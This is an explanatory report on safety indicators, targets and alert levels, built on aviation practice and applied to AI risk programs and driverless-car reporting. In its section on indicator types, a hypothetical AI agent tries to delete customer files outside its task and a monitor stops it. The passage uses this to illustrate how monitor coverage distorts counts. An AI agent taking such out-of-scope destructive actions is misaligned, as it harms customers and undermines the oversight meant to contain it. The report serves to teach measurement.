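# Safety performance indicators and targets for AI risk management programs

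## What safety indicators, targets and alert levels are

A safety performance indicator is a data-based measure for monitoring and assessing how safely an organisation or system performs. Airlines, airports and aviation authorities rely heavily on these indicators. They agree on what to count, set targets for it, and investigate when the figure passes an alert level set in advance. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the authorities that regulate them, could use a similar method. How well it carries over depends on details that are easy to overlook: what qualifies as an event, how much activity the count covers, and who is responsible for responding.

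### Safety management systems and AI risk management programs

In aviation, safety indicators are part of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and improving them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, requires governments to impose an SMS on international airlines, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services, certified airports and several other kinds of operator. The newest rules, in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), took effect for operators on 26 November 2026 and extend the duty to certified heliports and to international operators of remotely piloted aircraft. They divide an SMS into four components: policy, objectives and resources; risk management; assurance; and promotion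 (training and communication). Indicators belong to assurance, where the organisation finds out whether its controls work in practice. SKYbrary's *Safety Performance Monitoring and Measurement*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, lists mandatory and voluntary incident reports, audits, staff surveys and the routine recording of ordinary flights as sources of data for indicators.

An AI risk management program consists of the people, rules and routines that a company building or deploying AI uses to look for ways its systems could cause harm, put protections in place and respond when something goes wrong. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, this includes testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release and monitoring how people use it afterwards. AI has no equivalent of aviation's Annex 19 to fix the components worldwide,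 so programs differ between companies and countries. Researchers have still been borrowing from older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, including lessons about reporting accidents and near misses. It describes this branch of research as quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. That optimism may be justified for frameworks, but whether it is justified for measurement depends on how a working indicator fits together.

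### One indicator with a target and an alert level

A runway excursion is an aircraft running off the side or end of a runway. Suppose a country's aviation authority records 100 excursions per million departures and decides to halve that rate within four years. (The figures follow an example in ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), which gives them per million movements.) The indicator is the number of excursions per million departures.

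A safety performance target is the value the authority wants the indicator to reach by a stated date. In ICAO's example, the target is a rate of 50 after four years, with a first milestone of below 78 after one year.

An alert level is a value of the indicator that requires investigation or action once it is crossed. Aviation manuals also call this a "trigger". For example, the authority might set it at 110.

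The first year's result can now fall in three ranges. At 75, the authority has met its target. At 90, it has missed the target even though excursions have become rarer. It will want to know why progress is slow, but it does not have to open an investigation. At 115, the rate has crossed the alert level and someone must investigate. There can be a wide gap between the target the authority hopes to reach and the alert level at which it must act.

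ICAO treats crossing an alert level as a sign that the activity has moved past a predetermined limit. It does not prove that anything has failed. The crossing brings in people with the power to act, who may review the circumstances and decide to change nothing. One way to set the level is to calculate it from the indicator's past average and spread.

Many useful indicators have neither a target nor an alert level. ICAO notes that Annex 19 does not require a trigger, or alert level, for every indicator. ICAO's *Safety Performance Management Methodologies Series Runway Excursion* includes sample measures for airports, some of which have no target either. One of these is the number of reported runway surface deficiencies. ICAO advises airports to watch the trend and interprets a rise as a sign of a maturing reporting culture. An upper limit could discourage staff from reporting deficiencies,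 and a quota could lead them to report trivial ones.

### Lagging, precursor and leading indicators

A lagging indicator measures events that have already happened, such as runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. ICAO's manual illustrates the types of indicator with birds at an airport. Bird strikes are a lagging indicator. Birds that people or radar detect near aircraft are a precursor indicator, which is a lagging measure of frequent, minor events that can come before a serious one. A leading indicator measures the activities and conditions meant to keep the system safe, such as scaring birds away, or mowing the grass and controlling nearby crops to make the airfield less attractive to them.

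The three measures are more informative together than alone. Serious accidents are so rare that an organisation may have one or none in a year, and ICAO warns that a record with few accidents can create false confidence in an operation that is close to disaster. Detections near aircraft happen often enough to show a trend. Scaring patrols are easy to increase because the airport fully controls them. They are also weak evidence of safety, because an airport can double its patrols without driving away any birds. If patrols increase and both detections and strikes fall, the airport has some reason to credit the patrols. If strikes fall but detections stay the same, the cause may be luck.

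The labels are used somewhat inconsistently. ICAO's manual classes unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land outside set limits, as precursors to runway excursions, but its later sample sheet lists them as leading indicators. This matters little as long as it is clear which event could lead to which.

A similar chain could occur with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In this example, the harm is the loss of a customer's files.

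| Kind of indicator | Airport and birds | AI agent and customer files |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Bird-scaring patrols | Share of agent sessions in which a monitor checks commands before they run |
| Precursor | Birds detected near aircraft | Attempts to delete files outside the task, stopped by the monitor |
| Lagging | Bird strikes | Deletions that destroy customer files |

The AI chain is more complicated because the monitor both provides the protection and supplies the precursor data. Suppose agents make 500 attempts a month to delete something they should not. If the monitor covers 40 per cent of sessions, the company finds about 200 of these attempts. If the company extends coverage to 80 per cent, it finds about 400. The precursor count has doubled, even though the agents behave as before and the customers are better protected. The company can correct for this by dividing the detected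 attempts by the number of *monitored* sessions, provided those sessions resemble the rest.

### Why a count needs an exposure denominator

That division is the most important piece of arithmetic in the subject. An exposure denominator is the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as flights, miles or conversations. Dividing a count by it gives a rate:

rate per million = (events ÷ exposure) × 1,000,000

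A hypothetical chatbot company logged 12 incidents of dangerous medical advice in March and 18 in April, a rise of 50 per cent. Users held 4 million conversations in March and 9 million in April, so the rate fell by a third, from 3 incidents per million conversations to 2. Both measures matter, because the average conversation became safer but the company had six more incidents to deal with.

*Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) shows what goes wrong when an authority acts on counts. A runway incursion, which is different from an excursion, occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway's protected area. The paper covers 27,079 incursions over 17 years at 565 American airports with control towers, or 29.4 per million take-offs, landings and other operations that the towers logged. The US Federal Aviation Administration identifies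 problem locations on airfields by a fixed count of three or more incursions in a calendar year, or an average of one a year over a decade.

If the three-a-year rule were applied to whole airports, it would flag both a hub with 500,000 operations and a small field with 20,000 if each had three incursions. The hub's rate would be 6 per million operations, about a fifth of the national figure, while the small field's would be 150 per million, about five times the national figure.

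The small field's high rate does not settle the matter either, because dividing by traffic does not correct for having only a handful of incursions to count. At the national rate the field should expect about 0.6 incursions a year, and if incursions arrive at random it will still see three or more in roughly one year out of 45. Among a hundred such airfields, about two would reach three in any given year by chance. Most of those would have fewer the next year whatever anyone did, so any measure taken in between, such as repainting the taxiway markings, would appear to have worked. Kolomiiets makes this criticism of the federal rule, attributing part of the improvement at flagged locations to such a return towards the average. Even after statistical adjustment, the plausible range for an airport in the middle of the ranking spanned 134 places.

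It also cannot make one kind of event a proxy for another. In the same data, airports' ranking by incursions per operation had almost no correlation (−0.08) with their ranking by how likely an incursion was to be severe.

The rate also depends on the denominator. In aviation, a movement is a take-off or a landing, so an ordinary flight makes one departure and two movements. A rate of 100 excursions per million movements is therefore about 200 per million departures. ICAO's manual uses both units in discussing its excursion example. This is harmless in a teaching example, but comparing one country's rate per movement with another's rate per departure would be misleading.

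Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, extend the point to AI systems in general. A system with more users or harder tasks has more chances to fail in public, so they treat exposure as part of the evaluation question, to be settled before anyone reads the counts. They add that comparing two systems requires matching conditions of use and matching rules for which events get recorded, as well as a denominator.

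Public data on AI incidents mostly fall short of this. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. In a simple model, the count is the product of the three. If use doubles and the reported share of harms rises by half, the count triples even though the technology is no more dangerous. *The Agent Incident Registry (2026)*, a catalogue of failures by AI agents, has the same limit and states that it does not estimate how common such failures are or which vendor is riskier. Its entries come from public disclosures, so companies that disclose more look worse. It also gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims there were.

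Some researchers use stand-ins for the missing denominator. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven, taken from California's records, which is close to the true denominator. For deepfakes, it uses the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given to the main deepfake software, discounted with age. A star is a bookmark, so it is a poor measure of how many fake videos a user has made. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds use growing substantially faster, which would mean the incident rate is falling. The direction held up under extensive checks, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The incident index combines near misses with actual harms, and the usage index relies heavily on consumer products, although the study is mainly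 concerned with business use and agents.

### Four candidate measures for AI

Four measures seem the most natural safety indicators for AI developers and regulators. The first is the incident count, a lagging indicator that needs a denominator to become a rate. The second is the number of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are precursors, and the number recorded depends heavily on how hard a company looks for them.

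A safeguard failure rate is the share of defined attempts or test scenarios in which a protective measure did not work. If testers make 200 attempts to get past a filter and 6 succeed, the rate is 3 per cent. The rate depends on which attempts are chosen, and real attackers may try different ones, so it is less straightforward than its built-in denominator makes it look beside the other indicators.

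Time to remediation is the time from a stated starting point, usually detection, until a safety problem is shown to be fixed. Because it is a duration, it needs no exposure denominator. The calculation has to account for problems that are still open, because an average of only the completed fixes leaves out the slowest ones.

ICAO wants the definition of any indicator to state what it measures, in what units, and who is responsible for acting on it. With a little added, that gives five questions to put to each case:

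1. What does the measure count, and who decides whether an event qualifies?
2. Over what exposure? A developer might divide by users, conversations, agent sessions or tests, and get a different answer each time.
3. Against what target, and by what date?
4. Who acts when the figure crosses its alert level, and what can they make the organisation do?
5. How can the number mislead? Reporting habits change, small samples jump about, and a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

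## Aviation: from safety objective to alert level

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* follows the runway excursion example from the first decision to the year the figures worsen. The first step is to set a safety objective, a short statement of what the organisation wants to achieve. An objective can describe an outcome, such as fewer excursions, or a process, such as getting staff to report more hazards. It does not need a number, provided the indicators and targets under it show whether safety is holding steady or improving.

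### One indicator from objective to action

The organisation in ICAO's example starts from 100 excursions per million movements in 2018 and aims to halve the rate to 50 by 2022. Its interim milestones are below 78 in 2019, below 64 in 2020 and below 55 in 2021.

ICAO describes this as a reduction of about 12 per cent a year, which is correct only as an average share of the starting rate (12.5 points a year for four years). The milestones drop by 22 points in the first year and 5 in the last, because ICAO expects faster gains early on. A program that copied the method but cut its rate each year by 12 per cent of the current value would still be at 60 after four years.

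The organisation meets its 2019 target. In 2020 it misses the target of 64, and the rate passes the alert level in two consecutive reporting periods. To decide what to do, the managers need more than the excursion rate, which ICAO links to two other indicators: unstable approaches per 1,000 landings, and the share of pilots trained to fly stable ones. If unstable approaches have risen and training has lapsed, the managers have an obvious place to start. If unstable approaches have not changed, the cause may lie elsewhere, perhaps in a runway that drains badly.

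All this depends on everyone calculating the indicator the same way. ICAO lists six things that each definition should contain. The right-hand column shows how an authority might fill them in for excursions.

| What the definition should contain | A possible entry for runway excursions |
|---|---|
| What the indicator measures | Aircraft running off the side or end of a runway on take-off or landing |
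| Its purpose, and whom it should inform | To manage excursion risk; for the authority's head of safety and the airports |
| Units, and any rules for the calculation | Excursions ÷ movements × 1,000,000 |
| Who collects, validates, monitors, reports and acts | Airports collect; analysts validate, monitor and report; the head of safety acts |
| Where or how to collect the data | Mandatory incident reports and control tower logs |
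| How often to collect, monitor, analyse and report | Collection every month, review every quarter |

Organisations usually base their first indicators on data they already have, and ICAO accepts this as a start. It expects them to review their indicators periodically and drop those that duplicate others, have served their purpose, or show the same value period after period.

### Alert lines from last year's figures

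An organisation could choose its trigger by judgement. The method that ICAO has long taught calculates it from the indicator's own past, using the average and the standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from their average:

standard deviation = √(Σ(x − μ)² ÷ N)

Here x is each past value, μ is the average of those values and N is the number of them. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, a short teaching note, gives the example of an indicator that stood at 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 in four successive years. The average is 3 and every value is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The next year's alert lines are one, two and three standard deviations above the average, at 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

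The rules for reading the lines come from the third edition of ICAO's manual, published in 2013. Teo (2015), in *Safety Performance Measurement*, a set of workshop slides from Singapore's aviation authority, gives them as follows. An alert occurs when:

- any single point is above the line at three standard deviations;
- two or more consecutive points are above the line at two;
- three or more consecutive points are above the line at one.

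The points have to be consecutive to trigger an alert. In a quiz from Teo, April, July and October all rise above the lowest line, and the correct answer is that no alert has occurred.

Teo's main example is the number of reportable incidents per 1,000 flight hours among a country's airlines. The table shows the counts from the slides and the rates calculated from them, to three decimal places.

| Month | Last year: hours | Incidents | Rate | This year: hours | Incidents | Rate |
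|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 51,837 | 10 | 0.193 | 51,635 | 9 | 0.174 |
| February | 48,406 | 15 | 0.310 | 44,295 | 8 | 0.181 |
| March | 53,354 | 7 | 0.131 | 48,323 | 10 | 0.207 |
| April | 52,513 | 4 | 0.076 | 47,176 | 11 | 0.233 |
| May | 54,037 | 9 | 0.167 | 47,469 | 13 | 0.274 |
| June | 52,673 | 6 | 0.114 | | | |
| July | 54,086 | 5 | 0.092 | | | |
| August | 54,043 | 13 | 0.241 | | | |
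| September | 52,383 | 7 | 0.134 | | | |
| October | 53,042 | 10 | 0.189 | | | |
| November | 51,353 | 7 | 0.136 | | | |
| December | 53,006 | 9 | 0.170 | | | |

Last year's twelve rates average 0.163, with a standard deviation of 0.062. This year's alert lines are therefore 0.225, 0.287 and 0.350. The target is 0.155, which is 5 per cent below last year's average.

The rate has risen every month this year, and May's is more than 50% higher than January's. There is no alert yet because April and May are above the lowest line but below the middle one, so whether an alert is raised next depends on June. If the airlines fly 48,000 hours in June, 11 incidents will raise an alert and 10 will not. Teo's slides round to two decimal places, which makes April's rate and the lowest line both 0.23. The third decimal place is needed to see that April's rate is above the line and counts toward an alert.

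In this case, the target gives an earlier warning than the alert lines. To finish the year at 0.155, the airlines would have to average 0.112 from June to December. Last year their monthly rate was that low only twice. By the end of May the authority can see that it will probably miss its target, although no rule yet requires anyone to investigate.

Most of the variation in the table could be luck. Last year the airlines had 102 incidents, or 8.5 a month. If incidents arrive at random and the underlying risk never changes, chance alone will give the monthly rates a standard deviation of about 0.055, and the actual figure was 0.062. Under the same assumptions, an indicator has about a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alert in a given year. An authority watching twenty such indicators should expect about one false alert a year, which seems tolerable.

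Missed changes are the bigger worry. If the airlines' true incident rate doubled, an alert would almost certainly follow within a few months, but if it rose by a quarter, the chance of an alert during the year would be slightly under one half. Collecting data over longer periods or combining it across several operators would make smaller increases easier to detect, but longer periods delay the response.

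The yearly reset can also hide a slow deterioration, because each year's lines are based on the year before and the alert level rises with the rate. A rate that worsens by 10 per cent a year nearly doubles in seven years, but each year it looks only slightly worse than the last. Comparing each year with a fixed reference year, as the excursion example does with 2018, would show the cumulative increase.

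ICAO became more cautious about triggers in the manual's fourth edition. It notes that an erratic history produces a more generous trigger, so the least predictable operations can deviate furthest before an alert. It also says that triggers suit purely technical systems such as aircraft engines, which yield large amounts of reliable data, but are arguably less relevant where people and technology interact. They interact in most of aviation and in a chatbot with millions of users, so the same concern applies to alert levels for AI.

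### Who agrees the numbers

An airline picks indicators that suit its operations and history. The national authority has its own set for the whole country. ICAO sees some benefit in the authority also choosing certain indicators for every operator to monitor and share. Until November 2026, ICAO also recommended that authorities make sure each operator's indicators and targets were acceptable to them.

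The "acceptable level of safety performance" stood above all these. It was the level that a country's authorities agreed its civil aviation should reach, expressed through indicators and targets. Annex 19 required every country to set one. This is difficult because a country has many indicators, covering matters as different as serious incidents and audit findings, and there is no natural way to add them up.

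Teo shows one way to combine the indicators into a single score. An indicator of serious events, such as the airlines' accident rate, earns 4 points if it raises no alert and 3 more if it meets its target. An indicator of less serious matters earns 2 points and 1 point for the same results. Teo's hypothetical country has three serious indicators and eight less serious ones, and scores 26 out of a possible 45 points, or 57.8 per cent. Teo then suggests that 60 per cent could be the acceptable level for the next period.

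The country could reach its acceptable level of safety performance in a year when its airlines had an abnormal number of serious events. Suppose that next year the airlines' rate of accidents and serious incidents crosses its alert level, which subtracts 4 points. Meanwhile, the airports' audit results and the number of warranty claims on aircraft parts both return below their alert levels, which adds 4 points, and the audit results also meet their target, which adds 1 more. If nothing else changes, the total is 27 out of 45, or exactly 60 per cent, which is enough to reach the acceptable level.

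The definition did not require a country to use a score like this, but a country that did not want one had to express a single level some other way. Many countries evidently struggled. By 2023 ICAO was proposing to remove the concept from its standards, and 83 countries and 8 international organisations commented on the wider package of changes. When ICAO announced Amendment 2 to Annex 19 in July 2025, it cited the challenges countries had faced in establishing such a level and the lessons they had learned from trying.

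Since the amendment took effect in November 2026, countries must establish indicators, "supported by qualitative means as needed", and targets "where appropriate", to monitor the safety of their aviation system and their progress towards their own objectives. The amendment removed the acceptable level, and a country no longer needs a target for everything it measures. ICAO also redefined an indicator as a metric that can show progress towards a safety objective, which ties it more closely to the reason for measuring.

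Authorities now have to follow many operators, each with its own indicators, instead of one figure for the whole country, so their job is no easier overall. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of slides for a regional meeting in Cairo, marks the provisions that ICAO strengthened. ICAO used to recommend that authorities review the safety performance of individual operators. It now requires them to monitor that performance and to periodically assess the SMS of most kinds of operator. It also recommends that they make sure operators' measurements take account of the national ones, where appropriate.

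ICAO expects the change to take two to five years, partly because it is hard to find meaningful indicators that the available data can support. It has published a new *Safety Intelligence Manual*, which it says covers how to collect, process, analyse and share safety data. ("Safety intelligence" is ICAO's term for what decision makers can learn from analysed safety data.) Advice on choosing indicators and targets stays in the *Safety Management Manual*.

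One of the new data rules is relevant to anyone designing a similar system for AI. Countries must now use categories for safety reports that match standard ones, so that they can compare data consistently. Before the amendment, ICAO only recommended this, although aviation had been counting incidents for decades.

### When reports rise and risk falls

Many aviation indicators count reports, so they depend on people noticing something and deciding to write it down. ICAO calls the resulting distortion "reporting bias" and says that staff may report too little after a change in working practices, until they have accepted it, and too much after a change in the legal protection of reports.

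Under Annex 19, countries may not use voluntary safety reports to discipline or prosecute the people involved, except in cases such as those where the facts point to gross negligence or a crime. Staff who trust this protection will report more. Suppose an airline's flight recorders show 500 unstable approaches in one year, of which pilots report 50. The airline then improves its protection for reporters, and the next year the recorders show 450 and pilots report 90. Reports have risen by 80 per cent, while events have fallen by 10 per cent. The rise would probably have crossed an alert level based on reports and led to an investigation, even though the airline was getting safer.

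The recorders matter here because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Without such an independent record, the number of reports cannot show how common a problem is. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, for example, collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States. Because the reports are not a random sample, NASA tells users of the database not to infer from them how widespread a problem is. The reports can show that a problem exists and roughly the minimum number of times it has happened.

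Voluntary reports are still useful. A single report can reveal a confusing taxiway sign or a badly worded checklist, and either can be fixed without calculating a rate. An airline can use voluntary reports to find hazards and recorder data to track trends. The problem arises when it sets a target or an alert level for the number of reports and treats the result as a measure of danger.

### Whether better indicators mean safer flying

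Even a well-built indicator may have little to do with accidents. KCAA's *Safety Performance Management* (2023), guidance for operators from Kenya's civil aviation regulator, states that no direct measure of safety exists for a company, and that in most cases nobody can establish a simple relationship between a particular safety action and the final outcome. Accident counts arrive too late to act on. They also leave out the underlying conditions, and a chance event can draw attention and money to something that has little bearing on the next accident.

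The Kenyan regulator responds by focusing on the processes that are supposed to keep flights safe. It borrows this reasoning from quality management, which holds that a company should check its process when it cannot measure the output directly. For example, an airline might track the share of changes to its operating procedures that went through a risk assessment first. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that doing more of the process makes flights safer.

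Comparing an airline's activity figures with its incident figures is a poor way to check that assumption. An airline may respond to a rise in incidents with more audits and training, so the two figures can rise together even if the audits help. Airlines also run their SMS in different ways, so two airlines that report the same number of audits may have done very different work.

A better test would measure the effect of a single control. If an airport repaints its taxiway markings, it can compare vehicle collisions per movement before and after. ICAO recommends lagging indicators for this purpose, provided nothing else has changed, but in practice something else usually has. The comparison is more convincing if the airport repaints only some areas at first and compares them with the others over the same months.

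### Targets of zero

Zero might seem the natural target for accidents. The moral case for it is that an airline that announced a target of two deaths next year would have to explain why it found those deaths acceptable. A target of zero is also easy to understand and leaves no room for haggling over the number.

A target of zero, though, is nearly useless as a measurement for rare events. An airline whose true risk is one serious incident every two years will meet the target in 61 per cent of years by luck alone. If its risk doubles, it will still meet the target in 37 per cent of years. Managers can therefore learn very little from a year without a serious incident about which of these two risk levels their airline has. Even after 100,000 flights without an accident, an airline can be 95 per cent confident only that its true accident rate is below about 30 per million flights.

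A target of zero also stops working as soon as the airline misses it. One serious incident in January puts the year's target out of reach, and for eleven months it gives nobody any guidance. The statistical alert method breaks down as well. Twelve months at zero have an average of zero and a standard deviation of zero, so all three alert lines for the next year lie at zero and a single minor event crosses every one of them. This is one reason for ICAO's advice to reconsider indicators that return the same value every time. (Zero also gives staff a motive to keep quiet about what they see, a problem that the Texas City refinery shows in a harsher form.)

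An objective only has to state the desired outcome, so an airline can adopt "no fatal accidents" as its objective. It can then set numerical targets for events common enough to measure, such as unstable approaches per 1,000 landings, and aim to reduce them each year. For some indicators, ICAO prefers to specify the desired direction of change rather than a fixed number, because nobody can say in advance what the right number would be.

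## Automated driving: disengagements, crash reports and injuries per mile

Automated driving is the area of AI that already has a usable denominator for measuring exposure, which is miles driven. Companies log the miles their cars drive, and road authorities estimate how far people drive in the same places. The United States has three public measures for assessing driverless cars, and each supports fewer conclusions than it first appears to.

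| Measure | What it counts | Who decides what counts | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's disengagement reports | Switch-offs of the self-driving mode during testing | Largely the company | Which company's cars are safer |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes with automation on shortly before or during impact | A federal agency writes the criteria and companies apply them | How likely a crash is per mile |
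| Injury crashes per mile, against human drivers | Crashes with a reported injury, divided by driverless miles | Usually the company, which also builds the human benchmark | Safety on other kinds of road, or failures that injure nobody |

Lin and colleagues use these measures to show how accurate data can still fail to support a comparison. They describe four mismatches:

- In a construct mismatch, the counted event is a poor stand-in for what people want to know. Takeovers by a test driver, for example, are not the same thing as danger.
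- An exposure mismatch arises when counts come from different or unknown amounts of driving.
- A domain mismatch arises when the cars drove in different conditions from those the claim covers.
- In a capture mismatch, organisations notice, define or record events differently.

### How a disengagement rate can improve on paper

In 2014 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often they "disengaged". According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, a disengagement occurred when the self-driving mode was switched off because the technology had failed or safety required it. Dividing miles by disengagements gives a figure that looks like a safety score.

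It is often hard to tell whether safety *required* a takeover. A test driver who brakes early for a cyclist may have prevented a collision or may only have been careful. Official descriptions of the reporting duty also differ. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, says the old duty covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that read the definition narrowly would report far fewer events than one that read it as the DMV does.

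Suppose a company's cars cover 100,000 miles and its test drivers take control 200 times. The drivers consider 50 of those takeovers necessary. Engineers then simulate all 200 situations without the takeover, and 10 end in a collision.

| What the company reports | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 200 | 500 |
| Takeovers the driver considered necessary | 50 | 2,000 |
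| Takeovers that prevented a simulated collision | 10 | 10,000 |

The reported disengagement rate varies by a factor of twenty, although the cars and the roads are the same. The company could also improve the rate by testing on quieter streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous, even though the reported rate would improve.

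The reports also left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. That total excludes simulation, private roads and testing in other states, and companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. A company that moved its most reliable cars into commercial service therefore removed them from the disengagement statistics. The DMV stated that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but a table with a number for each company encourages readers to compare them.

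### What California counts now

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reporting, which the DMV concluded had provided no meaningful safety insight. Companies will instead report:

- system failures, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably;
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely;
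- hard braking during testing, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour;
- miles travelled, and crashes in the federal format.

Hard braking is the least open to dispute because a car's sensors can measure everything in its definition. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Hard braking is also a sensible precursor indicator. The California Assembly briefing cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

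But the count will include both a car that rightly brakes hard for a child and one that brakes hard for a plastic bag. Companies must report the type of object that seemed to trigger the braking. The DMV dropped a plan to make them also describe all the contributing factors, because collecting that information would have taken too much manual work.

The definition of a system failure still depends on judgement. If the software is running normally but misjudges a cyclist, and the test driver grabs the wheel, one company might call that degraded performance and another might not. Companies also helped to choose the measure by which the state will judge them. They collectively opposed wider disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more closely connected to safety, and the California DMV agreed, for good reasons.

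Read literally, the new definition of immobilisation would leave out a car that blocks a lane for an hour and then drives on by itself. Waymo robotaxis behaved similarly during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when they stopped in the road because the traffic signals were out and eventually finished their trips. The definition could, however, include a car that a protester has disabled by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, as activists did in 2023.

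The new rules give the California DMV more practical ways to act on the figures. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) lists the narrower restrictions now available, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. This resembles an alert system without a fixed alert level, because the DMV acts when it judges that public safety requires it.

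### Crash reports without miles

Companies have less room to exclude crashes than takeovers by defining them narrowly. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person stays fully engaged in driving.

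The order counts any impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, such as when its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two others. The automation must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash just because its system handed control back one second before impact.

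For driverless systems, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. It reports less serious crashes monthly if it expects more than $1,000 of damage, or if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. For example, if a van backs into a stationary robotaxi, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company need not report the crash, but it must if the robotaxi backs into the van.

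NHTSA introduced the damage threshold in June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes after that date could be due to the rule change alone.

Incomplete crash data is a bigger problem for driver assistance than for automated driving. NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that some manufacturers receive detailed crash data almost immediately, while others may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company with better equipment can therefore look more dangerous because it learns of more of its crashes. Reports may also be unverified, and several can describe the same crash.

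The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so even a perfect count of crashes would not give a crash rate. The California Assembly briefing lists 1,352 reported crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. It interprets these figures as a sign of where companies operate, and they show little else.

Matching the conditions is also difficult, because a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether the car was inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions the system is built for. A researcher would want that information to correct a domain mismatch.

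The order is meant to alert NHTSA to possible defects, and one well-described crash can justify an investigation even without a crash rate. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order lasts three years from April 2025, and California will require the same crash data even if the federal government stops.

### Waymo's injury rate

Waymo operates the cars, so it can supply the missing mileage. Its September 2026 analysis covers 271 million driverless miles up to June. The company found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

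Those two figures imply the others. If 841 is 82 per cent of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185:

human benchmark = 1,026 ÷ 271 ≈ 3.8 injury crashes per million miles

Waymo = 185 ÷ 271 ≈ 0.7 injury crashes per million miles

If crashes occur at random, a count of 185 leaves a range of roughly 79 to 85 per cent around the reduction, so chance is a minor concern. The result depends much more on the human benchmark, which nobody can observe directly. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and estimates of traffic in the areas where it operates.

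Human and robotaxi crash rates are hard to compare because people do not report every crash to the police, while a robotaxi records nearly every bump. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported and the benchmark adds them back, removing that correction would lower the human rate to about 2.5 per million miles and Waymo's advantage to 73 per cent. The correction is debatable, but it cannot account for the whole difference, because the benchmark would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold.

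The human benchmark also has to be the number of vehicles in crashes per mile, because Waymo's figure is the number of times one of its cars was in a crash. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, so counting it once would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are in two-car crashes.

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, notes that the differences are larger for pedestrians and cyclists. Loupia calls the results promising but warns that they depend on the method. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. That estimate is based on fewer events because serious crashes are rarer.

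The total of 841 avoided crashes is a poor indicator of current safety, because it will rise for as long as Waymo does better than the benchmark. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If its injury rate doubled next quarter, the total would still rise by about 120, and the cumulative reduction would fall only from 82 to 79 per cent. An alert level would need to use quarterly rates, separated by city and type of road.

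Waymo has also produced the evidence people use to judge its safety. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the operator has the best data but is the least independent of the result. They do not dismiss company studies, since outsiders often cannot calculate a rate without the company's mileage. They ask for open definitions and methods, and for outside researchers to repeat the work where possible.

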